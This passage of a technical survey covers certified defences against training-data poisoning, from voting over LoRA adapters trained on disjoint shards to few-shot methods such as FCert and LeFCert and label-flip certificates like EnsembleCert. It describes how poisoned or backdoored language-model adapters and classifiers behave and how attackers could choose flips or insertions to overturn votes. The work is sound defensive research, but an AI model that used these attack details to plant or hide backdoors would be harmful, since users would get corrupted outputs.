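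Like the adapters' shorter training, voting itself may explain part of the fall, even if the poison reached every adapter. If each of 20 backdoored adapters independently mentioned Tesla a third of the time, a majority would mention it only about 4% of the time. Holding the same vote over 20 independent answers from the single poisoned model could show how much the shards contribute.

### Random sampling and a deterministic proof

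The voting theorem assumes that a head always casts the same vote if nobody has changed its shard. But language models usually pick tokens at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature τ, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to one. At τ = 0.25, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes about 84–16, and as τ approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token.

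Ghitu and Wicker sampled at a temperature of 0.25 for stability and 0.15 for validity. The proof covers sampled votes only if each head uses the same random numbers whether the training data is clean or poisoned. Otherwise, heads trained on untouched shards may change their votes. A service can keep the numbers the same by computing them from the prompt, the position in the answer and the head's index. The certificate then covers the particular answer that these numbers produce.

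Fixing the random numbers separately for each head makes the vote repeatable, but heads can then disagree even when they assign the same probabilities. For example, two identical heads that each give one token a 60% chance and another a 40% chance agree only 52% of the time when they sample independently.

Work on privacy offers a solution. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, trained 128 LoRA adapters on a frozen GPT-2 model and had them vote on each token. At every step, the system draws one random number u_v for each candidate token v from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Every adapter uses the same numbers and votes for the token with the largest value of

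(log p(v)) / τ + u_v,

where p(v) is the probability that this adapter gives to v. A known property of the Gumbel distribution ensures that each adapter's vote, taken alone, is still a correct random sample at temperature τ. But identical adapters now always agree, and similar ones usually do. If one adapter gives two tokens 60% and 40% and another gives them 50% each, they disagree 10% of the time, compared with 50% when they sample independently.

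Once the system has drawn the numbers, every vote is fixed, so the poisoning theorem would apply as long as the draws do not depend on the fine-tuning data and the software is repeatable. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani fixed several GPU settings and checked that the votes were bit-for-bit identical. Their adapters have no poisoning certificate, because each training record goes to 64 of the 128 adapters.

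Their experiments also suggest a reason to sample tokens. Long texts became repetitive when the adapters always voted for their most likely token. Repetition is easy to predict, so the adapters agreed more, and the privacy loss looked smaller than it would be for normal text. A certified radius could look too large for the same reason. Sampling with shared random numbers brought repetition close to that of human writing over 256 tokens.

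The adapters may vote only for the 200 tokens that the frozen backbone ranks as most likely, which could also strengthen validity. For the same preceding text, no amount of poisoned fine-tuning data could produce a token outside this list. The protection is limited because many harmful answers consist of ordinary words.

### Agreement on probabilities

Validity as Ghitu and Wicker define it needs a list of harmful outputs. The method of Kalai and colleagues does not. It combines k models that can both write answers and compute the probability of an answer, and it assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. One model, picked at random, writes an answer y. The system then computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and accepts the answer with probability

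(mean of the s smallest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities).

If the method rejects an answer, it tries again. After R rejections, it gives no answer. It will almost always reject an answer that is likely only under a few corrupted models.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of harmful answers, the chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. The set can include every possible wording, and nobody has to list them.

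The theorem should apply to adapters trained on disjoint shards, although it is not about training data. With 20 adapters, three poisoned examples leave at least 17 adapters clean, so s can be 17. If each clean adapter gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers and R is ten, the combined system gives it at most once in 1,000 answers. The guarantee allows random sampling, but it only limits harm and does not ensure the same answer as before the attack.

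The system may often return no answer. For each possible answer, take the mean of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it, and let Z be the sum of these means. The chance of getting no answer after R attempts is (1 − Z)ᴿ. With ten attempts, this is about 3% if Z is 0.3 but about 90% if Z is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, which would make Z small.

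In a July 2026 test reported in *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues trained two adapters to end each answer with a joke. One also learned to begin every answer with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The adapters did not agree on a complete answer to any of the 64 requests, because neither would have written the other's opening.

#### Combining suppliers and training a single model

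Narang and colleagues instead look for agreement at each token. Their simplest rule gives each token the lowest probability that any adapter gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. They use this rule to generate new answers to all the training prompts, then train a single new adapter on those answers. In the joke test, the new adapter kept the joke in 94% of answers and never used either opening. It also runs as fast as one model, which removes the main practical objection to voting over hundreds of adapters.

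They designed the method for a different attacker, a supplier who corrupts everything it delivers. They point out that a budget of poisoned examples does not describe this attacker, so they train one adapter per supplier. With one shard per supplier, a partition vote over four suppliers could withstand at most two corrupt ones, and only if all four agreed before the corruption and ties went to the original answer.

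The lowest-probability rule helps validity but hurts stability. A single corrupt adapter can do little to promote a harmful token if the others give it a low probability, but it can block any token by giving it a probability near zero. Narang and colleagues also tried a looser rule that requires support from only three of four adapters. This rule recovered jokes that one supplier had not taught, but allowed more harmful output. In a separate test with medical questions, the number of bad answers out of 80 rose from 1 with one corrupt adapter to 13 with two and 36 with three.

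Narang and colleagues don't offer a certificate against poisoned examples, and training a single model on the combined answers would make one hard to obtain. The new adapter learns from all the answers, so voting guarantees an unchanged adapter only up to the smallest radius of any answer. With thousands of answers, some votes will almost certainly be close to a tie, which makes that radius small. Inserting an example into a supplier's dataset also adds a prompt to the new training set, so the trainer would need to take the prompts from a trusted source.

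## Few-shot classifiers: votes or trimmed distances

A partition vote needs enough labelled data to fill many shards, but a standard few-shot test task has only 25 labelled images, five for each of five classes. Several certified methods use the frozen features of these images directly, without training any voters.

### Votes with one example per class

If each shard gets one example of every class, five examples per class make five shards, each with its own head. When all five heads agree, changing two still leaves a 3–2 majority, but changing three can change the outcome. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed two, however good the backbone is.

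With one example per class, a prototype head picks the class whose example is nearest to the input. One poisoned example can easily flip such a head, so the usual pessimistic assumption that any poisoning flips a head's vote is close to the truth here.

It is also better to deal the examples to the shards class by class than to assign them by hash. If a hash sends 25 examples to five shards at random, a given shard has no truck about 33% of the time, and a prototype head cannot vote for a class it has never seen. All five shards contain a truck only about 4% of the time. Dealing assigns examples by position, which is unsafe when an attacker can insert examples, but few-shot papers usually assume that the attacker can only alter examples and that the number per class stays fixed. Under that assumption, each altered example affects only one shard.

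Bagging has the same problem. A subsample of five images, drawn with replacement from the 25, contains no trucks about 33% of the time. "Truck" can then get at most 67% of the votes, and the highest-scoring of the other four classes gets at least 8%. The gap is at most 59 percentage points, so the bagging formula certifies no more than one altered example, even with perfect features and unlimited heads.

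### Nearest neighbours: one vote per example

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares the input's feature vector with that of every training example, finds the K closest, and predicts their most common label. Each neighbour is a voter, and there is nothing to train. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved that this vote has certified radius

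r = ⌈(n_a − n_b + u) / 2⌉ − 1,

where n_a and n_b count the neighbours labelled with the winning class and the runner-up, u is 1 if the winner would win a tie and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 70 "truck" neighbours and 20 "car" neighbours, the radius is 25 or 24, as it was for 100 heads with the same votes.

The formula divides by two because one poisoned example can replace at most one neighbour.

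- An inserted "car" close to the photograph becomes a neighbour and pushes out the most distant one, which may be a truck.
- If the attacker deletes a neighbouring truck, the next closest example takes its place, and this may be a car.
- An altered example can leave the neighbourhood, enter it, or stay in it with a new label. Each of these changes at most one neighbour.

In every case "truck" loses at most one vote and "car" gains at most one, so the margin shrinks by at most two. Altering an example does no more harm than inserting one, whereas in a partition an edited photograph can change two shards. The trainer needs a tie-breaking rule, one that poisoned data cannot influence, for examples at equal distances. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking them by a cryptographic hash.

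#### Results on CLIP features

Liu and colleagues tested nearest neighbours on the same CLIP features as their bagged probes. The radii are averages over correctly classified images.

| | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, bagged probes | 97.9% | 90.7% | 62.9% |
| Accuracy, nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 86.5% | 58.3% |
| Average radius, bagged probes | 70.3 | 359 | 19.5 |
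| Average radius, nearest neighbours | 138.7 | 929 | 51.6 |

Nearest neighbours had radii 2 to 2.6 times as large as those of the bagged probes, and the advantage barely shrinks if wrong answers count as zero. Liu and colleagues explain that the radii differ because one poisoned example can appear in many bagged subsamples but replaces very few neighbours. The probes are more accurate because training fits them to the task.

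These averages do not show which method is better against a small attack. The probes are 1.6 to 4.6 points more accurate before any poisoning, and may stay ahead for the first few poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues chose K from values between 100 and 5,000 to maximise the average radius. Accuracy fell as K grew, so a trainer who expects a small attack could choose a smaller K and narrow the gap.

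Jia and colleagues also compared nearest neighbours with a partition vote, using hand-designed edge features instead of a pretrained backbone. They set the methods up to have similar accuracy without poison. Against 1,000 poisoned MNIST images, the certified accuracy of their best nearest-neighbour version was 22.9 points above bagging and 40.8 points above a partition vote with 2,500 shards. Much of the 40.8-point gap comes from counting each altered image as able to change two shards, which means that 2,500 shards can certify at most 625 alterations. The partition vote would have done better against inserted images or changed labels.

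#### Neighbours within a fixed distance

The best version counts a vote from every training example within a fixed distance of the input, so the number of votes varies. Inserting an example therefore removes no existing votes and changes the margin by only one.

This version also allows a collective certificate for test inputs with different predicted labels. Suppose one photograph has "truck" ahead by five votes, another has "car" ahead by five, and the attacker can alter three examples. The three altered examples could land near both photographs and add three votes to a rival label in each. The attacker would still have to remove two "truck" votes from the first photograph and two "car" votes from the second. No single example has both labels, so this takes four removals, and an attacker limited to three could change either prediction but not both. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned images, the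 collective certificate raised certified accuracy by 15.1 points.

None of this helps much when examples are scarce. If the dataset contains only five trucks, at most five neighbours can be trucks, and the radius with K = 5 is again at most two.

### FCert: averaging the middle distances

A vote records only which class came closest and discards by how much. Wang and colleagues keep the distances in FCert. For each class, FCert measures how far the input's feature vector lies from those of the class's m examples and sorts the distances as d₁ ≤ … ≤ d_m. It drops the q smallest and the q largest and averages the rest:

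R = (d_{q+1} + … + d_{m−q}) / (m − 2q).

It predicts the class with the smallest R. By default, q is as large as possible. With five examples per class, q is two, so only the median distance remains.

Suppose an attacker alters t examples of one class, with t no larger than q. To raise R as far as possible, the attacker replaces the t smallest distances with ones at least as large as d_m. The averaged window then slides t places up the original list:

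highest R = (d_{q+1+t} + … + d_{m−q+t}) / (m − 2q).

Still larger distances gain the attacker nothing, because FCert drops them. To lower R, the attacker replaces the t largest distances with very small ones, and the window slides the other way:

lowest R = (d_{q+1−t} + … + d_{m−q−t}) / (m − 2q).

In the paper's example, a class has distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and q is one. Without poison, R is the average of 2, 3 and 4, which is 3. Altering one example can raise R to at most 4, the average of 3, 4 and 5, or lower it to no less than 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. If FCert averaged all five distances, one example placed far enough away could raise the result almost without limit.

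A prediction is safe against r altered examples if the winning class's highest possible R stays below the rival's lowest possible R, for every rival and every way the attacker could divide the alterations between the two classes. Altering examples in other classes as well doesn't help the attacker. Wang and colleagues also prove that the resulting radius is tight, since an attacker who alters one more example can force a tie or a different prediction by overwriting some examples with copies of others from the same class.

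#### Why distances can beat votes

Suppose the truck distances are again 1 to 5 and the car distances are 3.5, 4.5, 6, 7 and 8. With q = 2, the medians are 3 and 6, so FCert predicts "truck". An attacker who can make two alterations has three options.

| Examples altered | Highest R for "truck" | Lowest R for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Two trucks | 5 | 6 |
| One truck and one car | 4 | 4.5 |
| Two cars | 3 | 3.5 |

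"Truck" stays closer every time, so the radius is two. If the same ten images are classified by vote, the result depends on which truck shares a shard with which car. If the truck at 4 shares a shard with the car at 3.5, and the truck at 5 with the car at 4.5, two of the five heads vote "car" and the radius is zero. A more favorable pairing gives five votes for "truck" and a radius of two.

FCert removes this element of luck but does not raise the maximum, because three altered examples in a class of five are a majority and can move the median anywhere. For a fixed total of poisoned examples, FCert and the partition vote have essentially the same limit, about half the number of examples per class, and FCert can only increase the share of inputs that come near it.

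### FCert compared with votes over prototype heads

Wang and colleagues tested FCert on CIFAR-FS, tieredImageNet (a subset of ImageNet) and photographs of bird species. They used two backbones, CLIP and DINOv2, which Meta pretrained on 142 million images. The tasks had five, ten or fifteen classes, with as many examples per class as there were classes. The partition vote had one shard for each example in a class, and bagging used 1,000 heads. All the voters were prototype classifiers.

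Without poisoning, FCert was about as accurate as ordinary few-shot classifiers. Under attack, its certified accuracy was higher than that of the partition vote, bagging and nearest neighbours. It also exceeded the accuracy of undefended prototype classifiers and linear probes under one particular attack. Tests on newsgroup posts, with text features from Google and OpenAI, gave the same ranking.

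Some of these tests let the attacker alter r examples in every class. In a five-class task, even r = 1 allows five altered examples, enough to reach all five shards, so the partition vote's certificate guarantees nothing. FCert limits the damage to each class separately, so it can certify up to two altered examples in every class, or ten of the 25.

An appendix reports FCert's accuracy under an actual attack of this kind on the bird photographs, with 15 classes, 15 examples per class and q = 5. Accuracy was 98.0% without poison and 94.0% with four altered examples per class, or 60 of the 225. It fell to 53.6% with six altered examples per class, which is more than FCert trims from either end, and to zero with eight, which is a majority of each class.

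#### A second comparison

Lai and colleagues compared the methods under a fixed total number of altered examples, using CLIP and five-class tasks with ten examples per class. The table gives certified accuracy against zero, one and three altered examples. Their method, LeFCert, also uses the class names.

| Method | CIFAR-FS (0 / 1 / 3) | tieredImageNet (0 / 1 / 3) | Birds (0 / 1 / 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
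| Nearest neighbours | 80 / 76 / 48% | 82 / 76 / 56% | 86 / 78 / 46% |
| Partition vote | 88 / 86 / 60% | 88 / 82 / 66% | 94 / 92 / 66% |
| FCert | 88 / 84 / 72% | 92 / 88 / 70% | 96 / 88 / 66% |
| LeFCert | 98 / 98 / 96% | 98 / 96 / 92% | 96 / 94 / 84% |

Here FCert is only slightly better than a vote. With three altered examples, it leads by twelve percentage points on CIFAR-FS and four on tieredImageNet, and ties on the bird dataset. With one altered example, the vote is ahead on two of the three datasets. With five, none of the four methods certifies anything. Each figure comes from 50 test images, so a gap of four points is a difference of two images.

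Lai and colleagues also classified scientific papers by topic, using a backbone pretrained on citation networks and text. Without poison, the partition vote was more accurate than FCert on both datasets (75% to 71% and 65% to 53%). With three altered examples, FCert led on both (31% to 26% and 19% to 16%).

#### Computing cost and the choice of heads

A partition vote is fast enough to use at this scale. On the bird photographs with CLIP, Wang and colleagues measured 7.6 milliseconds of training per test image for FCert and 10.1 for the partition vote, and each then classified the image in about 0.4 milliseconds. Bagging took 284 milliseconds to train and 14 to classify, and a single linear probe took 112 milliseconds to train.

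They used prototype heads partly to save time, since each few-shot task has new examples and needs new voters. That makes sense for bagging, where 1,000 linear probes would take nearly two minutes per task, but a partition vote over five probes would have taken about half a second.

The choice probably matters little when each head has one example per class, because a probe trained on those examples can do little more than pick the nearest one. It limits the comparison more when the vote uses fewer, larger shards, where a probe could learn which features separate the classes. It also leaves out heads that start from the class names. The voting theorem would allow such heads, but neither paper tests them, so LeFCert's lead over the partition vote reflects extra information as well as a different way of combining the examples.

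### Adding the names of the classes

LeFCert starts from FCert's distances and adds a term for the label text, a phrase such as "a photo of a truck" that CLIP encodes as it does for zero-shot classification. LeFCert computes

score = (sum of the kept image distances) + λ × (trimmed average distance from the class's examples to its text) × (distance from the input to the text).

It predicts the class with the lowest score. The setting λ controls how much the text counts, and λ = 0 gives FCert.

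The attacker cannot change the label text. The trainer writes it and the frozen encoder processes it, so altering the examples does not change the distance from the input to the text. But the average distance from the examples to the text depends on the examples, so LeFCert trims this average too and bounds it with the same sliding window.

On CIFAR-FS, the names raised accuracy without poison from 88% with FCert to 98% with LeFCert. On tieredImageNet, they raised certified accuracy against three altered examples from 70% to 92%. On birds, the two methods were equally accurate without poison, but certified accuracy against three altered examples was 84% with LeFCert and 66% with FCert. So the names can make predictions more stable without making them more accurate.

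The examples may contribute little to these results. Lai and colleagues set λ to 25, and only two image distances per class remain after trimming. The distance to the text therefore has more weight than both image distances together, unless the class's examples lie within an average of 0.08 of their label text on a scale from 0 to 2. They say that the text should count for more when the examples lie close to it, but multiplying the two distances makes it count for less. This does not invalidate the certificate.

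The paper does not include CLIP's zero-shot classifier among its baselines, though it would be a natural check. With five altered examples, LeFCert's certified accuracy is zero, while the zero-shot classifier would keep all of its accuracy.

#### Variants of LeFCert

LeFCert-C, the collective method mentioned earlier, tries every way of dividing the attacker's budget among the classes, counts the test inputs that could fail under each division, and takes the highest count. With five classes and four altered examples, there are only 126 divisions. Most of its large lead over FCert on CIFAR-FS comes from the class names, since plain LeFCert already certified 90% against four altered examples and the collective count added only four points. The collective count added more on tieredImageNet, where FCert certified 49%, LeFCert 71% and LeFCert-C 85%.

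Two other variants certify predictions against more altered examples by assuming that the attacker makes only tiny changes to each image. LeFCert-L adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their features, which limits how far a small change can move the average. LeFCert-LD also cleans the noisy copies with an image-generating model. On tieredImageNet, LeFCert-LD certified 48% of test images against seven altered examples, while every method in the table above certified none.

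This guarantee is much weaker because it does not cover changed labels or replaced images. The attacker may change an image by at most 0.1, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to its pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is enough to change only about 650 of an image's 150,000 values by one brightness level each. Against three altered examples, LeFCert-LD certified 74%, while plain LeFCert certified 92% even when the changes were arbitrary. LeFCert-LD also took about an hour on ten tasks that LeFCert finished in under six seconds.

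### Choosing between the methods

LeFCert has the strongest published results when each class has a handful of examples and a name that describes it well. The trainer should still test the zero-shot classifier first, since it may be nearly as accurate and has no limit on its radius.

Many tasks have no useful class names, and for those, FCert and a partition vote offer similar protection against a fixed total of altered examples. FCert is the better choice if an attacker might alter examples in every class, and it doesn't require the trainer to pair examples in shards. Its certificate assumes that the number of examples per class stays the same, so it suits a small set that the trainer picks by hand but not one that strangers can add to.

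With hundreds of examples per class, nearest neighbours and votes over probes both become practical, and the certificates for both can cover inserted examples. Nearest neighbours are preferable if the trainer fears a large attack and the backbone already groups the classes well. Probes are preferable if accuracy without poison matters more, or if only some of the backbone's features are relevant to the task, because a probe can learn to ignore the others. Distance-based methods need a fixed list of classes, so only the vote applies to text generation with adapters.

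## Whether certified heads need many shards

The voting certificates so far assume that one poisoned example can change a head's vote. Ten heads can therefore certify a radius of at most five, even if each head was trained on 5,000 examples and a single bad label would not change its vote.

A linear head on frozen features is simple enough to check. Suppose the trainer fits a probe by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights. The probe's score for class c on an input x is

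s_c(x) = w₁(x)·y₁c + … + w_n(x)·y_nc,

where y_ic is 1 if training example i has the label c and 0 if not. The influences w_i(x) come from

w(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K holds the dot products between the training examples' feature vectors, k(x) holds their dot products with the features of x, and I is the identity matrix. The formula does not use the labels, so if an attacker relabels example i from "truck" to "car", the "truck" score falls by w_i(x), the "car" score rises by the same amount, and nothing else changes. The trainer can therefore calculate the effect of any set of label changes.

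When λ is tiny, a probe with many features and few examples fits nearly every label, including false ones, and one training image close to x can determine the prediction. The influences approach k(x)/λ as λ grows, so each example's weight becomes proportional to its similarity to x, and no single example among thousands has much effect.

### EnsembleCert: what it costs to overturn a vote

Mohgaonkar and colleagues use such calculations in EnsembleCert, a white-box certificate for a vote over disjoint shards. For each head and each class, the trainer first finds the fewest label changes in that head's shard that would move its vote to that class. The trainer then finds the fewest label changes in total that would change the outcome of the overall vote.

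Suppose three heads all vote "truck", and ties go to "truck". The table gives the number of label changes needed to move each head.

| | To "car" | To "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Head 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Head 3 | 5 | 8 |

The ordinary certificate gives a radius of one, because changing two heads can create a new majority. But it takes at least 4 + 5 = 9 label changes to get two heads to vote "car", and at least 3 + 7 = 10 to get two to vote "ship", so the vote withstands any eight label changes.

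An attacker can also take votes from the winner without giving them to the rival. If ties went to "car", four changes could move head 1 to "car" and three could move head 2 to "ship". These seven changes would leave each class with one vote, so "car" would win the tie and the radius would be six.

With many heads, this is a version of the knapsack problem. To help a rival overtake the winner, the attacker chooses one option for each head. A head that votes for the winner can stay as it is, move to the rival (which closes the gap by two votes), or move to whichever other class requires the fewest changes to the training data (which closes it by one). A head that votes for a third class can stay or move to the rival, which also closes the gap by one. Dynamic programming finds the combination that requires the fewest changes, and its running time grows with the square of the number of heads.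 The trainer repeats this for every rival, takes the smallest total and subtracts one.

A third class might overtake both the rival and the winner as votes change. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this does not affect the result, because the calculation for that third class would then give an equal or smaller number of label changes. If one label change is enough to change any head's vote, the result is the ordinary radius, so EnsembleCert never certifies less than the plain vote.

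### ScaLabelCert: flipping the most influential labels first

The same paper introduces ScaLabelCert to find how many labels an attacker must change to alter each head's prediction. It covers ridge regression and support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that try to leave a wide gap between two classes. In an SVM, a constant C limits how much weight training can give to any one example. These weights normally depend on the labels, which makes the worst attack hard to find. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) finds it with an exact optimisation method that is practical for at most a few hundred labelled examples.

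ScaLabelCert avoids the difficulty by making C small. Let Q_ij be the similarity between training examples i and j. If

|Q_i1| + … + |Q_in| ≤ 1/C

for every example i, then every example gets the maximum weight C, whatever the labels are. The score is again a weighted sum of the labels, in which each example's weight is proportional to its similarity to x.

Suppose seven training images contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2 to the score for "truck" against "car". The total is 12, so the head votes "truck". Flipping an image's label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the first label reduces the total to 2, and flipping the second as well reduces it to −6, so the head votes "car". No single flip is enough, so the radius is one. In general, the attacker must flip contributions that add up to more than half the total, and flipping the largest first takes the fewest flips.

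With more than two classes, the attacker ranks labels by how far changing each one would close the gap between two classes. This gives the exact radius of a single head, but only a lower bound for moving the head to a particular class, because a third class may score highest instead. A lower bound is enough for a valid certificate, and in the experiments it nearly equaled an upper bound.

For CIFAR-10, the heads used the frozen SimCLR features from Levine and Feizi. In theory, each head was an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no non-linear activation. Without an activation, the two layers together compute a linear function of the features, so these heads are close to linear probes. The MNIST heads also contained a convolutional layer.

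### Ten shards or a thousand

With strongly regularised ridge regression, a few large shards gave larger radii than many small ones. The last column of the table gives Levine and Feizi's results with the ordinary certificate, for comparison.

| Median number of label changes certified | Few shards, EnsembleCert | Many shards, EnsembleCert | Levine and Feizi |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 (10 shards) | 173 (1,000 shards) | 392 (1,000 shards) |
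| MNIST | 356 (12 shards) | 82 (1,200 shards) | 645 (3,000 shards) |

With SVM heads on CIFAR-10, the median hardly depended on the number of shards until there were so many that the two certificates coincided.

A single head trained on all the labels did better still. On CIFAR-10, one SVM kept some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 labels changed, 2% of the training set. On handwritten 1s and 7s, a single ridge classifier still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at an attack size where the best vote over such classifiers had fallen to zero. In a workshop poster, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (2026), the team asks whether partitioning limits robustness.

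A rough calculation suggests how splitting the data could reduce the radius. Suppose overturning a head trained on all the data takes R label changes. With k similar shards, overturning one head takes about R/k changes. If the heads all agree, the attacker needs to overturn only about half of them, for a total of about R/2, whatever k is. The radius halves because the attacker can ignore half the shards. This stops being true once R/k falls below one, because overturning a head always takes at least one changed label. Beyond that point, more shards raise the radius, provided the heads still agree.

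#### The case for many shards

The comparison between 10 and 1,000 shards holds λ fixed at 100, and the result depends on that choice. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of shards. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. A fixed penalty also affects a head trained on 50 examples much more than one trained on 5,000, so tuning λ separately for each number of shards might change the ranking.

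Levine and Feizi trained their heads differently, and their medians are also larger than all the EnsembleCert figures in the table. The real difference may be even larger, because Mohgaonkar and colleagues exclude misclassified images from their median, while Levine and Feizi include them.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that Levine and Feizi certified no CIFAR-10 image against more than 500 label changes, while the single SVM certified some against 1,000. But a vote over 1,000 heads cannot certify more than 500 changes under the ordinary theorem. Part of the difference therefore comes from the number of shards chosen.

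An earlier comparison also favoured sharding. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, certified linear classifiers on pretrained or self-supervised features without dividing the data. Their classifier gives the answer that would win most often if someone flipped each training label at random with probability q and retrained. For two classes, if the winner's share of these retrainings is p, the prediction withstands r label changes as long as

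r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q)·log(q/(1 − q))).

With q = 0.3 and p = 99%, this certifies only four changes. Certifying 167 requires the losing share to be about 10⁻⁵⁰. Sampling can't establish a share that small, but for least-squares classifiers a formula bounds p directly, without retraining. Even so, the method certified a median of 175 label changes on CIFAR-10, less than half of what Levine and Feizi later certified with 1,000 shards.

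More recent evidence is mixed. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) compared a vote over divided labels with the exact certificate from Sabanayagam and colleagues on a two-class citation network task. With 5% of the labels changed, certified accuracy was 66.5% for the vote and 68.7% for the exact certificate. With 10% changed, it was 36.2% for the vote and 32.6% for the exact certificate. The task had only a few dozen labels, and the vote's result at 5% varied widely between runs, so the two methods are close to tied.

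Sharding therefore seems unnecessary for heads that already average over thousands of labels, and may weaken their guarantee. It helps heads that follow their training data closely. Extra linear probes take little compute to train, but EnsembleCert takes longer with more shards. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about five seconds with 50 shards and almost two minutes with 500, though this includes time spent computing upper bounds that a service would not need.

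### Limits of the white-box certificates

As tested, both methods cover only changed labels. An attacker who inserts or edits an image also changes the similarities, so the calculation no longer holds.

For neural networks, ScaLabelCert is exact only in the limit of infinite width, where training is equivalent to ridge regression or an SVM that uses a similarity measure called the neural tangent kernel. According to Sabanayagam and colleagues, the outputs of a network of width w differ from the limit by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with high probability. Increasing the width from 1,000 to a million reduces this bound by a factor of about 16. Fitting a linear probe directly as a ridge regression or a small-C SVM avoids the problem, since the certificate then describes the actual head. But many probes are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct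 label. In those probes, each example's influence depends on the labels, so the simple ranking does not apply.

Strong regularisation can also reduce accuracy. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that a small C may not be the best choice on clean data, although they found accuracy on CIFAR-10 competitive. A weakly regularised head may be more accurate, but changing a few labels can change its predictions, in which case EnsembleCert adds little to the ordinary certificate.

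### Bounding the weights during training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general approach that works for any model trained by gradient steps. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight, which are equal before training. At each step, it calculates how far an attacker could push each weight up or down, by poisoning the current batch and through the effects of earlier poison, and widens the limits accordingly. At the end, the limits enclose every model an allowed attack could have produced. A prediction is certified if the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score.

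This covers edited inputs and changed labels. It can also cover arbitrary inserted examples if the trainer clips gradients, capping the effect any one example can have on a step. Calculating the limits usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

However, the limits are often very loose. For each weight separately, the program assumes that the attacker has poisoned the most damaging examples, though no single attack could do this for all the weights at once. It also lets the attacker poison a new set of examples in every batch. The errors build up from step to step and are especially large for cross-entropy with several classes. Useful guarantees often require unusually large batches or few passes through the data.

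Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured the looseness in *Abstract Gradient Training*, using an artificial task with 128 examples and ten weights, where the attacker could flip one label. The limits were 339.7 apart in total and took two seconds to calculate. A solver that treated the whole training run as one optimisation problem reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

On MNIST with changed labels, the partition vote gave stronger guarantees than bounding the weights at every attack size, but training its 3,000 networks took about 20 hours, while bounding the weights took a few seconds. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also bounded the weights of a linear layer on the SimCLR features for CIFAR-10, and certified far less than with ScaLabelCert. Still, using the bounds in EnsembleCert's vote with a small number of shards gave certified accuracy well above that of the ordinary certificate.

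Sosnin and colleagues ran an experiment close to the frozen-backbone setting. They pretrained a small network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out one kind of abnormality. They then trained only the final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed the missing kind. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels in each batch were wrong, so fine-tuning was guaranteed to help up to that point. Comparing a vote with zero-shot CLIP is the same test. The task had two classes, the case where the bounds are tightest.

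### Extending the certificates to arbitrary poisoning

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can find the worst attack exactly, even when the attacker replaces whole examples. It treats the poisoning, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. The models have a single linear layer, as probes do, but the datasets contain at most 320 training examples with ten features each. On one set of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst for up to five flipped labels, but not for six. A probe with 1,024 features and thousands of examples is far too large for this method.

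The small-C head may offer an easier way, though none of these papers uses it. Suppose the trainer scales every feature vector to length one, so that no similarity exceeds 1, and sets C below 1/n for the largest dataset size n that an attack could produce. Every example then has the same weight even in a poisoned dataset, and a class's score is effectively the sum of its examples' similarities to x. An inserted example can close the gap between two classes by at most 1, which an attacker achieves by inserting a copy of the test photograph labelled "car". Replacing a truck example whose similarity to x is Q with that copy closes the gap by 1 + Q.

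If there are 500 trucks with similarity 0.8 and 500 cars with similarity 0.6, the class scores are 400 and 300. The prediction then withstands 99 insertions or 55 replacements without any shards. Such a head is close to a prototype classifier, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that heads of this kind are weighted nearest-neighbour classifiers. The head would need testing on real features, where similarities between classes may be too high to leave a useful gap between the scores.

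Other probes lack a tight limit on how far one edited or inserted example can move a head's scores. Mohgaonkar and colleagues explain that EnsembleCert could combine such limits for small edits to inputs, but that calculating them efficiently is still an open problem. One option is to bound the weights. With stored features, the trainer can process a whole shard as a single batch, so an allowance of poisoned examples per batch is also an allowance per shard. If an edit can move an example to another shard, the certificate must count it in both.

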